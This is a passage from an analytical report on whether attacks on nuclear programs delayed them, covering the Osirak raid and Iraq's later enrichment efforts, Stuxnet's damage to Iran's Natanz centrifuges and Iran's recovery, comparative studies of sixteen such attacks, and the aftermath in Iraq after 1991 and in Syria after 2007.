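| reactor fuel | one bomb, too big for Iraq's missiles | mid-1991 | end of 1991 |
| Tarmiya, starting from low-enriched uranium | 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium | 1992 | 1993–94 or after |
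| Tarmiya, starting from natural uranium | 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium | mid-1993 | 1994–95 or after |
| centrifuges | 1,000 machines making 10 kg a year | 1994 | 1996–98 |

The top row gives the judgment of several members of the IAEA's Action Team, which ran the nuclear inspections after the war. The team concluded that Iraq could not have met Kamel's deadline. The estimate of mid to late 1991, which Albright calls highly uncertain, assumes that the Iraqis would have finished designing the weapon and made its metal parts. Iraq would have had difficulty making a second bomb from the same fuel because its methods wasted so much uranium.

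Albright's overall projection is that Iraq would have had enough material it made itself for a first bomb by about 1995, and for almost 20 bombs by 2000 if the centrifuges had succeeded. In 1992, Davis and Kay had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material. Albright's later dates are the better guide because he had monthly progress reports seized in Baghdad. He used them to show that inspectors had at first misread an Iraqi statistic and credited the Tuwaitha separators with far more productive running time than they achieved.

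The Iraq Survey Group was more pessimistic about the crash program, listing shortcomings in the centrifuge cascade, uranium recovery and weapon design that kept it from succeeding. Braut-Hegghammer writes that by then Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability", despite "gross inefficiencies". That is a fair description if the threshold means one crude bomb made from foreign fuel, but Iraq's own enrichment plants were years from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

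### From 400 scientists to 7,000

People who think the raid backfired often quote figures from Reiter, who wrote that after the attack the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (Scoblete, 2012) records that Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, repeated Reiter's sentence in 2012.

Reiter's footnote cites Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. All four numbers appear in the interview, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). Hamza gave it on 7 February 2003, weeks before the American invasion, which he supported. He said that 400 "scientists and technologists" had been running the program before the raid, and that Iraq had invested $400 million in the French reactor and the Italian plants that went with it. So he gave the $400 million as the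 price of civilian-looking equipment, not as the budget of a weapons program. That price may be low, since Davis and Kay put Iraq's loss from the bombing at $750 million in hard currency.

The larger pair of numbers predates the interview. In October 1991 David Kay, who had led inspection teams in Iraq, gave the US Senate an estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The following year he and Jay Davis valued all the program's equipment and labour between 1981 and 1991 at roughly $5–10 billion. Hamza's $10 billion matches the top of that range, and he may have been repeating their estimate. In 1993 the CIA also gave a figure of more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians in Iraq, but it may have been drawing on the same information as Kay.

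The growth in staff is well supported even without Hamza's account. The Iraq Survey Group counted no more than several hundred people in the enrichment office in 1982 and several thousand in the whole program by early 1991. The two counts don't cover quite the same group, but a roughly tenfold increase is believable.

The claim that spending rose 25-fold is far weaker, and nobody seems to have published accounts that would support it. Albright put the cost of all five enrichment methods that Iraq tried at more than $1 billion, a fraction of Hamza's total. For Tarmiya, he found Iraqi papers showing about $165 million for the buildings and power supply, while Davis and Kay had estimated $2–3 billion for the whole complex. Some of this gap exists because they counted different things.

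Reiter's sentence also treats ten years of growth as a single step. The June 1981 raid was not the reason Iraq hired 7,000 scientists. Iraq started with a few hundred, and much of the expansion probably came after 1987, when it began to build factories.

### The case that the raid backfired

Braut-Hegghammer grants that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower route, but she thinks the raid's most important effect was "a transformation and intensification of Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons" (quoted by Carpenter and Grufman). In a 2010 article excerpted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike Against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2011), she wrote that three months after the raid Iraq had a secret program with its own staff, ample funding and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein.

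Kahl also argued that the raid made Saddam more determined by exposing Iraq's vulnerability, and that it gave the scientists a chance to organize themselves better. The political scientist Richard Betts, in a 2006 essay that the New Statesman quotes, saw no evidence of any delay and thought the attack might have sped the program up. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, suggested that a "virtual" bomb program had become a real one. He wrote that anyone who claims the raid slowed Iraq down has to compare the risk from a reactor under safeguards with the risk from a secret enrichment program, and that he would rather have faced the reactor.

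The timing supports the view that the raid drove Iraq into a larger secret program. Jafar was back at work within three months of the raid, and Iraq decided to enrich uranium by the end of the year. He told inspectors that the attack had been a good catalyst for the enrichment program and that the program could not have gone ahead without it.

But he said this after the inspectors had caught Iraq cheating, and he complained to them that nobody had punished Israel, so blaming the raid suited him. Iraqi scientists had started on topics related to EMIS in the 1970s and were already considering enrichment methods when Israel attacked in June 1981. Iraq had also been buying large quantities of uranium since 1979, and the Iraq Survey Group found that it did not report all of the purchases to the IAEA. Saddam already had the ambition, but the raid seems to have turned scattered research into a funded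 program with someone in charge.

The raid sped Iraq up only if Saddam would otherwise have put off enrichment for some years, which seems likely. He was at war, his best physicist was in custody, and he hoped the reactor he was about to get would serve his weapons program. But the reactor would probably have disappointed him once it was running under French supervision, and he might then have turned to enrichment in, say, 1985. At the pace Jafar's group actually managed, it would have separated its first uranium around 1989, and inspectors in 1991 would have found a laboratory instead of a half-equipped factory.

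### The case that it bought time

Israel claimed the raid had set Iraq back at least a decade, according to Fields, and in 2002 the former prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Israelis still point to the raid as a model. Amos Yadlin, who flew on it and later ran military intelligence, began a defence of the June 2025 attack on Iran by recalling Osirak, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025).

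Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, made a more careful argument, which Reiter quotes. Pollack granted that the raid "merely set back" the program, but argued that the delay left Saddam without a bomb during both the war with Iran and the 1991 Gulf War, after which inspections and sanctions kept him from getting another chance. On this view, the raid only had to keep Iraq from getting a bomb before 1991, not delay the program by 15 years.

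That outcome depended heavily on Saddam's own choices. Israel could not have known in 1981 that he would invade Kuwait nine years later and bring inspectors into his factories. Bennett Ramberg, writing for the Arms Control Association, thinks that Iraq might otherwise have had a weapon by the mid-1990s. A defender of the raid can answer that delay is useful because it leaves time for something else to disrupt the program. According to a thesis on Israel's decision-making, summarized by History News Network, the two main uses of a preventive strike are gaining time and attracting international attention.

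Pollack's argument still depends on Iraq having been on course to build a bomb before 1991 if Israel had done nothing. Reiter doubts that it was, because Iraq had not finished designing the weapon by 1991.

But Iraq began serious design work in 1987–88 because it expected to have uranium a few years later. If it had expected plutonium in the mid-1980s, it could have started sooner. The weapon team did its first study in April 1987, and by January 1991 it was perhaps six to twelve months short of a device, on the inspectors' more generous estimate. A team that began in 1982 might have finished by 1987. The unfinished design of 1991 is therefore weak evidence of what Iraq could have done if it had obtained the material earlier.

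Iraq would still have needed plutonium, which is the weak point of Pollack's case, because making it in secret would have taken years of undetected cheating. Both sides can cite Hamza's testimony. Asked on CNN whether Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 if Israel had not bombed the reactor, he replied, "Oh, we were going to have one anyway, yes, by 1990." Reiter takes him to mean that Iraq would have had one without the raid, but "anyway" could as easily mean with or without it. In the same answer, Hamza said that it was difficult to cheat with that reactor and that it would have made much less plutonium than the Israelis estimated.

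The French fuel gives Pollack a better argument. If deliveries had continued, Iraq might have had two or three loads of 93 percent enriched fuel, or 25 to 37 kilograms, at Tuwaitha when the crisis of August 1990 began. Kamel's scientists could then have skipped the centrifuge step, the part of the crash program that was furthest behind. The raid ruled this out, but it would have been possible only if France had relaxed its staggered deliveries at some point in those nine years and never switched to Caramel fuel.

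Jeremy Tamsett, another defender of the raid, also argued that the attack drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Iraq's acquisitions in the 1980s are evidence against this. Besides the German centrifuge technology and the Yugoslav buildings, it obtained a Japanese high-speed camera and German X-ray equipment for its weapons work.

### The war with Iran

The Iran–Iraq War complicates all of these estimates. It began nine months before the raid and lasted until 1988, so it overlaps with nearly the whole period in which the raid's effects should show.

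The war with Iran may have caused some of the effects that people credit to the raid. The Independent attributes the end of Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms to both. Ramberg writes that the war drained Iraq's resources and threatened the regime's survival, which would be enough to slow a nuclear program. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only near the last year of the fighting. Work on the weapons complex at Al Atheer started in 1988, as the war was ending. If the war and a lack of money were holding the program back, its slow progress up to 1987 is weak evidence of how much harm the bombs did.

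The backfire argument has the same problem. Saddam was at war with Iran, a larger neighbor, and he might have wanted a bomb just as badly if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The war also brought in the German company that later supplied the centrifuge experts, which was already in Iraq selling equipment for missiles and other arms. And the war made the United States friendlier to Iraq, which Davis and Kay suggest may have helped the secret program escape notice.

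### "Set back" and "accelerated"

Both descriptions can be right, because they concern the timing of different routes to a bomb. Iraq never replaced the reactor, so the raid on 7 June 1981 ended its hope of getting plutonium that way. But the raid also led Iraq to start large-scale enrichment earlier, perhaps by several years, and probably increased the number of bombs it could have built by 2000. Albright projected that Iraq would produce 55 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from 1997, enough for more than three bombs annually, whereas Iraq estimated that Osirak could have supplied material for one bomb every four years.

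Nobody has shown whether the raid delayed or hastened a first Iraqi bomb. The fuel that Iraq tried to use in its 1990 crash effort would have been at Tuwaitha with or without the attack. The raid ended French deliveries, which kept that stock smaller than it might have become. It also brought Jafar back and started the secret program, which gave Iraq more of the people and skills that the crash effort drew on. The raid more likely brought a bomb closer if France would have kept strictly to its fuel rules, but it may have delayed one by years if France would have let fuel pile up.

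## How quickly did Iran replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke?

By late August 2010, Iran had more centrifuges installed at its Natanz enrichment plant than before Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of them, and its monthly output of enriched uranium had not noticeably dropped. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium recovered more slowly and did not pass its mid-2009 level until the winter of 2010–11. Some writers on AI treat Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage by software, as a model for attacking a rival's program. Analysts still disagree about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran, and a few doubt that it did much damage.

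### What the malware did

Iran began enriching uranium in the underground halls at Natanz in February 2007, using its first centrifuge model, the IR-1. The IR-1 is based on a European design from around 1970 that reached Iran through the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and it breaks often. Stuxnet attacked the plant's industrial controllers, the small computers that operate its valves and motors.

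The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an early version of Stuxnet that was apparently active by late 2007. It closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas kept flowing in. Pressure rose in the other centrifuges until the gas could solidify on the spinning rotors and unbalance them. The code attacked only six of the 18 cascades in a module and took over the monitoring system, so the operators could easily mistake the losses for ordinary breakdowns.

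A later version, which probably reached Natanz in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. David Albright's Washington research group, the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), describes a slow cycle in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). The code drove the centrifuges far above their normal speed for 15 minutes, waited about a month, slowed them down for 50 minutes, then waited another month before starting again. It also switched off the warnings and sent the operators false signals that everything was normal.

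The plant's controllers had no internet connection, so someone must have carried the malware in on a removable drive, perhaps without knowing it. Computer security companies discovered Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. Many experts suspected American and Israeli intelligence, but neither government had acknowledged a role by February 2011, when Joby Warrick wrote about the damage in the Washington Post.

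The attackers seem to have held back. In his half of Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay points out that they used the code to wear down the plant's efficiency, not to wreck the plant all at once. He thinks the planners worried about getting caught, and that "stealth also bounded the ambitions of the attack". If all the centrifuges had failed in one night, the plant's operators would have suspected sabotage.

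### Counting the machines

IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz about every three months, so outsiders can follow the damage much more closely than in Iraq. The inspectors recorded how many machines Iran had installed and how many it was feeding with uranium gas. The numbers differed widely because many cascades stood idle or spun empty under vacuum.

The table uses the IAEA's quarterly reports from February 2009 (IAEA 2009) onward, including *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010) and the November 2010 report annexed to the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010). Some of the 2009 and May 2010 counts are cascade tallies by Albright and colleagues, multiplied by 164. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones 2011) gives the machine counts for February 2011, and *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge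 at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond 2011) gives the last row. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about two-thirds uranium.

| Date | Machines installed | Machines fed with gas | Low-enriched gas made since 2007 | Recent monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | about 5,400 | about 3,900 | – | – |
| August 2009 | about 8,300 | about 4,600 | – | – |
| November 2009 | 8,692 | about 3,900 | 1,808 kg | about 83 kg |
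| January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 kg | 115 kg |
| May 2010 | about 8,500 | about 3,900 | about 2,430 kg | 120 kg |
| August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 2,803 kg | 116 kg |
| November 2010 | 8,426 | 4,816 | 3,183 kg | 133 kg |
| February 2011 | about 8,000 | 5,184 | 3,606 kg | 129 kg |
| Autumn 2011 | about 8,000 | about 6,000 | – | 150 kg |

The trouble first appeared in the second of the plant's three modules. In June 2009 Iran was enriching in 12 of that module's 18 cascades, and the whole plant had about 4,900 working centrifuges. By August it was enriching in ten of the module's cascades and by November in six, although workers kept installing new centrifuges in the third module. Between early November and the end of January 2010, they disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the second module's cascades. In the third module, they emptied one cascade and began emptying another.

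The January 2010 count of 8,610 includes the machines in the disconnected cascades. *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* (Albright and Walrond, 2010) gives 6,724 without them. Not every machine in those cascades was broken, and ISIS estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000.

The IAEA also had cameras on every entrance to the plant, and its staff later examined each item that had passed through. In Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, diplomats who had seen the agency's files describe workers carrying out crates of broken equipment between late 2009 and the spring of 2010. Two of them put the total at 900 to 1,000 machines. Hundreds of new machines came in through the same entrances. One diplomat said the Iranians were "determined that the IAEA's reports would not show any drop in production".

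By late May 2010 the number of disconnected cascades in the second module had fallen from 11 to five. On 28 August the IAEA listed all 54 cascades in the three modules as installed, with 8,856 centrifuges. That is more than the 8,692 installed in November 2009, which ISIS later called the peak. It exactly matches the total predicted in an analysis for NPEC, a Washington nonproliferation group, for when Iran finished the last cascade of the third module. Measured by installed machines, Iran had made up the loss about seven months after the January low.

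The recovery was less complete than that total suggests. In August, six cascades in the second module were not spinning, and the total soon fell again. In November 2010, the 54 cascades held 8,426 machines, about 490 short of their capacity of 8,916. That capacity included six cascades that Iran had enlarged to 174 machines each. By February 2011, the plant had about 8,000 machines in 53 cascades.

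Enrichment also stopped for at most a week in November 2010, for unexplained reasons. Inspectors found no cascades enriching on 16 November, and six days later Iran told them that 28 were running again. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) suggests that Stuxnet might have struck again, but Iran may just as well have stopped the plant to clean its computers.

### More uranium from fewer machines

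Iran's production of enriched gas rose while it was removing centrifuges. Between late November 2009 and the end of January 2010, it made about 115 kilograms a month, compared with an average of about 83 kilograms a month in 2009, using fewer machines than in the summer of 2009.

The centrifuges still running were working much better. Albright and Walrond calculated that the average working centrifuge's separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, rose from roughly 0.6 units a year in the autumn of 2009 to 0.9 that winter. Iran also wasted less uranium. The plant's cascades should use about 10 kilograms of natural uranium gas to make 1 kilogram of enriched gas, and over ten weeks that winter they used 9.8 kilograms.

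This looks like a selection effect. The first module, which had always run fairly well, was doing most of the enriching, and the troubled second module counted for little in the average. As Iran brought more cascades back, average performance fell. By the summer of 2011, the plant needed 13 kilograms of natural uranium hexafluoride for each kilogram of product, about as much as just before the attack. It also used 5,860 machines to make 150 kilograms a month, which would have taken about 4,820 a year earlier.

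Albright and Walrond offer other possible reasons for the decline. The oldest machines were nearly five years old, Iran may not have mastered the manufacturing, and Stuxnet may have shortened the lives of centrifuges it did not break. The published figures are too coarse to separate these causes, so the lower ratio in 2011 could be due to lingering damage or to Iran putting its worse machines back to work.

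### Why the machines were easy to replace

Iran was used to replacing centrifuges. Officials close to the IAEA told ISIS that IR-1 failures could reach 10 percent a year even in normal operation. In a plant with 8,692 machines, that would be about 870 a year, roughly as many as broke within a few months in late 2009. Iran had built Natanz to cope with frequent failures. When a centrifuge begins to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and engineers can swap it while the rest of the cascade keeps running.

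Iran also made the IR-1 centrifuges itself. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that Iran accepted constant breakage because it could make the machines faster than they crashed. Iraq could not replace the reactor it lost in 1981 this way, because it had bought the reactor from abroad.

The plant also had spare capacity. In November 2009 more than half of the installed machines were not enriching, and the 11 cascades that Iran then disconnected were among these, so removing them did not reduce production in the short run. Iran probably limited the damage further by leaving many cascades switched off for months, according to an ISIS study quoted by Iran Times, even though its engineers were unlikely to know what was breaking the machines.

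Iran had nothing to rebuild at Natanz except the centrifuges. The halls were intact, the staff were alive, and Iran still had all the uranium it had already enriched. Its total production of enriched uranium gas doubled between November 2009 and February 2011, despite the attack during that period.

### What Iran was running out of

Iran could build IR-1s at home but could not make everything that went into them. The rotor's flexible joints, called bellows, require maraging steel, a very strong alloy that Iran had to smuggle in. Sanctions and export controls also made it hard to get vacuum-measuring equipment and possibly vacuum pumps.

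ISIS estimated that Iran had enough material to make 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total. According to USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, which relays that estimate, about 9,000 were already in place and 2,000 had broken, so Iran could build only 1,000 to 4,000 more. If Stuxnet broke 1,000 of the 2,000, it reduced the number Iran could still build by between a fifth and a half.

The best argument that the attack did lasting harm is that Iran could replace 1,000 centrifuges once but might not have been able to do so three or four times. The plant had about 8,000 machines through most of 2011, which fits a program that was short of parts. A shortage would also fit what the IAEA found in February 2011 at Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, which was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges but still had none. But Iran was also changing Fordow's layout at the time, and it had less reason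 to hurry after other governments exposed the site in 2009.

The shortage did not last. By May 2025 Iran was running about 18,000 centrifuges at its three enrichment plants, many of them newer models, according to Iran Watch. ISIS's estimated ceiling depended on what Iran could buy or smuggle at the time, and Iran had years to obtain more.

### Did Stuxnet break them?

Stuxnet probably did break the centrifuges, though nobody has proved it. The losses were well beyond routine breakage, and they came at about the right time. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". He insisted that Iran had caught it before it could do harm, but six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".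 The code also fits the target, because it returns the motors to 1,064 hertz, almost exactly the normal setting of the IR-1 centrifuge.

However, IAEA inspectors examined the discarded machines and could not work out why they had failed. Iran told them that the centrifuges had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing. Stuxnet also searches for two particular makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed, and ISIS could not confirm that the plant used either. Langner adds that no one outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, so the trouble in the 2009 figures could in theory have had a different cause.

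The centrifuges in the second module may have failed because they were a bad batch, not because of Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues took this possibility seriously but thought it unusual that a second module would be worse than the first. A bad batch also doesn't explain why the machines ran for months before failing together. The two explanations could both be true, since weak machines would have been the first to break when the malware changed their speed.

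The figure of 1,000 centrifuges may also be too low. The early version of Stuxnet could have been destroying centrifuges unnoticed since 2007. ISIS found that up to 20 percent of the machines crashed during the plant's first phase, and that output per machine dropped sharply around the end of 2008. The early version's attack on the valves could explain both findings, but so could inexperienced operators. ISIS called its conclusion preliminary.

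### A delay of one to two years?

Iran took 17 to 20 months to regain its earlier number of working centrifuges, which roughly matches official estimates of a one- to two-year delay. It had about 4,900 machines enriching in June 2009, slightly fewer than that in November 2010 and more by February 2011. The recovery time supports the official estimates only if Stuxnet caused the whole decline, including the part that began in the summer of 2009, and it doesn't show when Iran could have had a bomb.

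Israel's outgoing intelligence chief said in January 2011 that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. Other intelligence agencies thought at the time that Iran could build one in less than a year if it expelled the inspectors and launched a crash program. A forecast like the Israeli one accounts for everything that might hold Iran back, from sanctions to its leaders' caution, so it can't be used to measure Stuxnet's effect.

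In February 2011, ISIS called the effect of the attack significant, in a passage quoted by Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). It thought that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium". PressTV, an Iranian state channel, quoted only this last finding. By the end of that year, Albright, in *David Albright's Blog*, and his colleague Andrea Stricker judged that Iran had "largely recovered".

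Gregory Jones, an analyst writing for NPEC, was much more critical of claims that Stuxnet had succeeded. He called reports of a slowdown a fiction, noting that Iran's output of enriched uranium was 60 percent higher in early 2011 than in 2009. He calculated that Iran could have used its stockpile and its 5,184 working centrifuges to make 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which he assumed was enough for a bomb, in a little over two months.

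Jones is right that output rose, but he compares it with output before the attack. The size of the setback depends on what Iran would have produced without Stuxnet. If all 8,692 machines installed in November 2009 had worked as well as the 3,772 that Iran was running that winter, Iran would have made about 265 kilograms a month instead of 115.

That overstates what the attackers achieved, because the idle machines were probably worse than those already running. Between August 2010 and autumn 2011, Iran put about 2,200 more centrifuges to work, and monthly output rose by only 34 kilograms. At the same output per machine, the 4,900 or so idle centrifuges would have added about 75 kilograms a month, or 900 kilograms over a year. That equals seven or eight months of production at the 2010 rate of around 120 kilograms a month. This rough figure assumes that Iran could have got all the idle machines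 running promptly without the malware.

Even a loss of that size would have mattered little for a first bomb, because Iran already had more low-enriched uranium than Jones's two-month route required. The time needed depended on the number of working centrifuges. With all 8,692 working equally well, the route would have taken about 40 days instead of 65. So on Jones's assumptions, Stuxnet may have added a few weeks to Iran's breakout time.

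Meanwhile, Iran was moving closer to weapons-grade material at a smaller pilot plant on the same site. It began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent there on 9 February 2010, within days of the inspectors' count of disconnected cascades, and said it wanted fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. A year later it had made 43.6 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to this level, using two cascades that Stuxnet had not visibly disrupted.

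### Did the attack help Iran?

In a 2013 article that the Cato Institute quotes, Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, from 839 to 8,271 kilograms. Lindsay also thinks the defence took little effort, whereas the attackers had spent years on planning and reconnaissance. Iran had neglected simple precautions, such as changing default passwords, and once outsiders found the malware, security experts around the world analysed it and issued fixes for free.

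In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, reviewed the IAEA figures and found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She judged the 2009 version of Stuxnet neither very effective nor well timed, and argued that it may even have helped Iran on balance. According to the summary of her argument in Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), Stuxnet had revealed weaknesses that might otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran had installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium further since the worm was discovered.

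Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, replied that the attack had significantly slowed enrichment, according to HuffPost UK's *Stuxnet Virus May Have Improved Iran's Ability To Enrich Uranium*. The inspectors' figures contradict this if he meant the amount of uranium Iran produced, but he may well be right if he meant that Iran would have produced more without the attack.

The claim that Stuxnet helped Iran overall is also hard to support. Iran was already adding centrifuges quickly before the attack, so having more of them in 2013 doesn't show that Stuxnet helped. The plant also ran no better in the first year after Stuxnet was discovered, when its centrifuges were getting less out of each kilogram of uranium. Iran surely learned something about protecting its computers, but that did not keep saboteurs from damaging Natanz again in 2020 and 2021.

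Albright also thought that the attack had almost certainly taken a psychological toll. Iran's leaders had learned that someone knew their most sensitive plant in detail and could get malware into it. "If nothing else, it hit their confidence," he told Warrick. The IAEA could not establish whether Iran had removed the malware, and the Iranians may not have been sure themselves. Some of this doubt had a practical effect, since any cascade they left switched off as a precaution enriched no uranium.

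But outside observers saw no sign that this loss of confidence had weakened Iran's resolve. Iran replaced the machines and kept working on better ones, and Glyn Davies, the American ambassador to the IAEA, saw the speed of the repairs as evidence of "a very substantial political commitment". Because the attack was secret, it also put little public pressure on Iran's leaders to change course. They may not have known about the attack for most of the period when the centrifuges were breaking.

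## Did other attacked programs recover?

Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War, and Syria apparently never tried to replace the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Iran did recover after saboteurs cut the power to its main enrichment plant in April 2021. Within five months the plant had as many cascades working as before, and by then Iran was also enriching uranium to 60 percent.

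### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom*, by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011), compares 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It includes any use of force by a state against facilities linked to a nuclear weapons program, if the attacker meant to delay the bomb. Braut-Hegghammer counted only three targeted attacks over the same period. The longer list also includes wartime raids, such as those by Iran and Iraq on each other's reactors in the 1980s and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1991.

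Kreps and Fuhrmann asked whether each attack delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, either directly, by destroying a plant, or indirectly, by making foreign suppliers unwilling to help again. They concluded that the peacetime attacks caused some delay, though not much. The wartime attacks were less effective because pilots often missed, or because nobody knew where the important sites were. They also found that the attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives an attacker the weakest case for striking.

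These conclusions rest on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) lists only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar in Syria. Historians still disagree about whether the Osirak raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it, and in 2011 it was too early to know whether Syria would rebuild. There were more wartime attacks, but they were not independent of one another, since Iraq bombed the same unfinished Iranian power reactor at Bushehr several times.

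Attackers also choose their targets, which could bias the results in either direction. Fuhrmann and Kreps's companion study of attacks that states carried out or seriously considered, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that states are more likely to strike when they expect the other side to use its bombs or behave aggressively. Leaders who seem that dangerous may also be unusually determined to rebuild, which would make attacks look less effective than they would be against an average program. But Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place, and Israel might not have attacked otherwise. That makes attacks look more effective than they would be against a scattered program.

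The study also doesn't compare attacked programs with similar ones that nobody attacked. Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003 without being bombed, so a program ending after an attack doesn't prove that the attack ended it. More data may not help much. Doreen Horschig's dataset for *Turning a Blind Eye* runs to 2023 and shows attacks becoming more common, but Horschig still describes it as small.

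### Iraq after 1991

American planners began the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20. One of the sites the planners missed was Furat, near Baghdad, where Iraq was reportedly making centrifuges. In October 1991, the Los Angeles Times reported the Pentagon's explanation that Furat "was thought during the war to be a general industrial facility".

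American officials disagreed about whether the attacks on Al Atheer, Iraq's complex for designing and assembling a nuclear weapon, had succeeded. The Pentagon's spokesman, Pete Williams, said they had "neutralized" it, but The New York Times had earlier quoted senior officials who considered the attacks on it a failure. Williams added that research during a war doesn't increase a country's ability to fight. That is a fair point if the aim was to keep Iraq from using a bomb in that war, but Al Atheer mattered a great deal to whether Iraq could have one a few years later.

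The bombing wrecked many of the buildings. But officials quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* said that important equipment and materials had survived and that Iraq was hiding them from inspectors. Nearly all the scientists and engineers had survived too, and the officials thought Iraq could reassemble them "at will" if inspections ended and other countries lifted their trade sanctions.

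Iraq was free to start again after 1981, but not after the 1991 ceasefire, whose terms let inspectors search for the weapons program and destroy it. Iraq demolished Al Atheer in 1992 on the inspectors' orders. By February 1994 the IAEA had closed off Iraq's quickest route to a bomb by shipping the last of its highly enriched reactor fuel out of the country, including the French fuel that Iraq had planned to use in its 1990 crash program.

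Even these inspectors missed a lot. Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons work, defected in 1995. According to a history of the program on exportcontrols.info, Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges. It also admitted that many of its weapons teams had stayed together, officially doing other jobs, which one inspector called "unreal career fields".

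Iraq had kept people and materials for restarting its nuclear program, and weapons inspectors were absent for almost four years after they left at the end of 1998. Yet the Iraq Survey Group later found no concerted effort to restart the program, so inspections alone cannot explain why it did not recover. Sanctions were still in force, the enriched fuel was gone, and the group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to end the sanctions before he rebuilt any banned weapons. The inspections, the sanctions and the loss of the fuel all followed from the same lost war, and nobody has a good way to measure how much each contributed.

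The bombing alone probably doesn't explain much of the result, because in the summer of 1991 Iraq still had its staff, its hidden equipment and enough reactor fuel for a crude bomb. But Iraq would not have accepted such inspections without a military defeat, and air power played a large part in that.

### Syria after 2007

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern Deir ez-Zor province. Bashar al-Assad's government denied it had been a reactor, cleared the ruins and obstructed the IAEA's investigation. In 2011 the agency's board declared Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). Inspectors got full access only after Assad fell in December 2024.

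A U.N. report has now confirmed that Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) also lists a fuel plant, a fuel store and a location meant partly for "planned reprocessing activities". The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters, including Al-Monitor (2026), that the reactor was "almost completed" when Israel bombed it. He said this type of reactor is very efficient at producing weapons material, but he would not judge what Assad's government had intended.

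Syria's al-Kibar reactor resembled North Korea's at Yongbyon, which has a thermal power of 25 megawatts according to NTI, an American nonproliferation group. Scaling down by power from Iraq's planned 40-megawatt reactor, which was also meant to use natural uranium, suggests al-Kibar would have produced 5 or 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, or enough for one bomb about every year and a half. Unlike Osirak, al-Kibar had no French technicians, imported fuel or inspectors. The claim that Israel's bombs delayed a weapon is therefore much easier to defend for Syria than for Iraq.

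Syria also kept nearly all its uranium. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a site outside Damascus, 55 tonnes of it already made into fuel rods (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). Grossi said Syria had made the fuel at home and hidden it so well that the inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Large quantities of graphite, which Syria's type of reactor uses to slow neutrons, survived at another location.

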